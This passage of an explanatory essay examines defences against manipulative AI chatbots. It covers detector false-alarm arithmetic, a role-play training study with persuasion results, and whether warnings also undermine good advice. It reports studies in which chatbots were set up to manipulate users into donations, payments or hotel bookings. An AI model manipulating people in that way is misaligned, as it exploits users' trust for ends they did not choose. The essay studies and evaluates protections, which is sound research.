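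False alarms would be common even with a much better detector. Suppose that 1 reply in 100 is manipulative, and that the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest replies. In 10,000 replies it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so the share of warnings that were justified would be

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

A user who believed every warning would mostly be distrusting honest advice, and one who noticed this would soon ignore the warnings.

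### Training by playing the model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare people for a persuasive chatbot with a tutorial of about 15 minutes, in which participants play a language model in training. They choose the most likely next word, imitate example answers and then pick the answers that would earn a higher reward, while a score tracks their performance. Some examples include stereotypes or manipulation, and participants also have to produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

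In the experiment, 274 Americans either played the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then used one of three chatbots.

| What the chatbot wanted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the role-play |
|---|---|---|
| **A donation to Save the Children** | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| **Money for no stated cause** | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| **A booking at a hotel it featured** | 60.0% | 44.7% |
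| **All three combined** | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The combined gap is 11 points, but by chance more of the role-play group met the chatbot that persuaded the fewest people, the one that asked for money without a cause. Giving the three situations equal weight in both groups reduces the gap to about 9 points. The overall effect was barely significant (p = 0.045), and none of the three gaps was significant on its own. Participants also knew the payments were imaginary, and people may be more careful with real money.

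The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted, so it is unclear why the tutorial worked. Its examples may have made people alert to persuasion without deepening their understanding of language models, or the result may be partly due to chance.

Fan and colleagues also found that people were more likely to be persuaded if they considered the chatbot more informative, sincere, respectful, engaging or effective in its role. The researchers found no reliable link between being persuaded and thinking the chatbot had clearly presented drawbacks as well as benefits. People who said they had relied on their own judgment rather than the chatbot's influence were less likely to have been persuaded.

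This last result is encouraging because people's sense of influence partly matched their behaviour. But they gave these ratings after deciding. Someone who has just booked the featured hotel knows the chatbot recommended it, and may judge the chatbot sincere to justify her choice. Someone who booked a different hotel has an easy reason to say she decided for herself. Recognising influence is harder when nobody has marked an option as featured.

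### Whether warnings spoil sound advice

The role-play reduced donations to a real charity by about as much as payments to a chatbot that was just trying to get money. The hotel result is harder to judge, since a featured hotel may be good or bad value. The training may have improved judgment as well as resistance. Among people who paid, those who had done the role-play promised the charity more and the other chatbot less. But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the other chatbot, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants who had done the role-play also found the hotel chatbot more truthful, even though they followed its recommendation less often.

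If most advice is good, general suspicion makes people lose much of its benefit. Suppose that 19 conversations in 20 move people toward a better decision, one moves them toward a worse one, and all move them equally far. A warning that halved every effect would halve the influence of the one bad conversation, but also that of the 19 good ones. It would help overall only if the bad conversation did more than 19 times as much harm as a good one did good. That is possible when a swindler is after someone's savings, but unlikely when the conversation is about a recipe.

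Smith's experiment can't settle the question, because all its participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful goal. Their trust in AI assistants in general fell after the study whether or not they had used the display, presumably because the researchers eventually told everyone about the manipulation. In Fan's study, trust in AI also fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale after both the role-play and the history video. Some of that decline may be healthy, since the participants had leaned towards trusting AI at the start.

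A statement of persuasive intent is more selective than general suspicion, because it doesn't apply to a chatbot that is only answering a question. But when a chatbot is trying to persuade, the statement weakens good arguments along with bad ones. If a health agency's chatbot explained a vaccine truthfully and said the agency wanted people to have it, it might persuade fewer of them than if it hadn't said so. The agency would still owe people the truth about its purpose, even though their reaction to it could leave them worse off.

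Researchers could test how much a warning also makes people reject good advice. They could ask questions with known answers and randomly assign people a chatbot that argues for the right answer or the wrong one, with or without a warning. Suppose the warning reduced the share of people misled by the dishonest chatbot from 40% to 20%. If the share helped by the honest chatbot fell only from 40% to 38%, the warning would have taught people to tell the two apart. If that share also fell to 20%, the warning would only have made people less likely to believe either chatbot.
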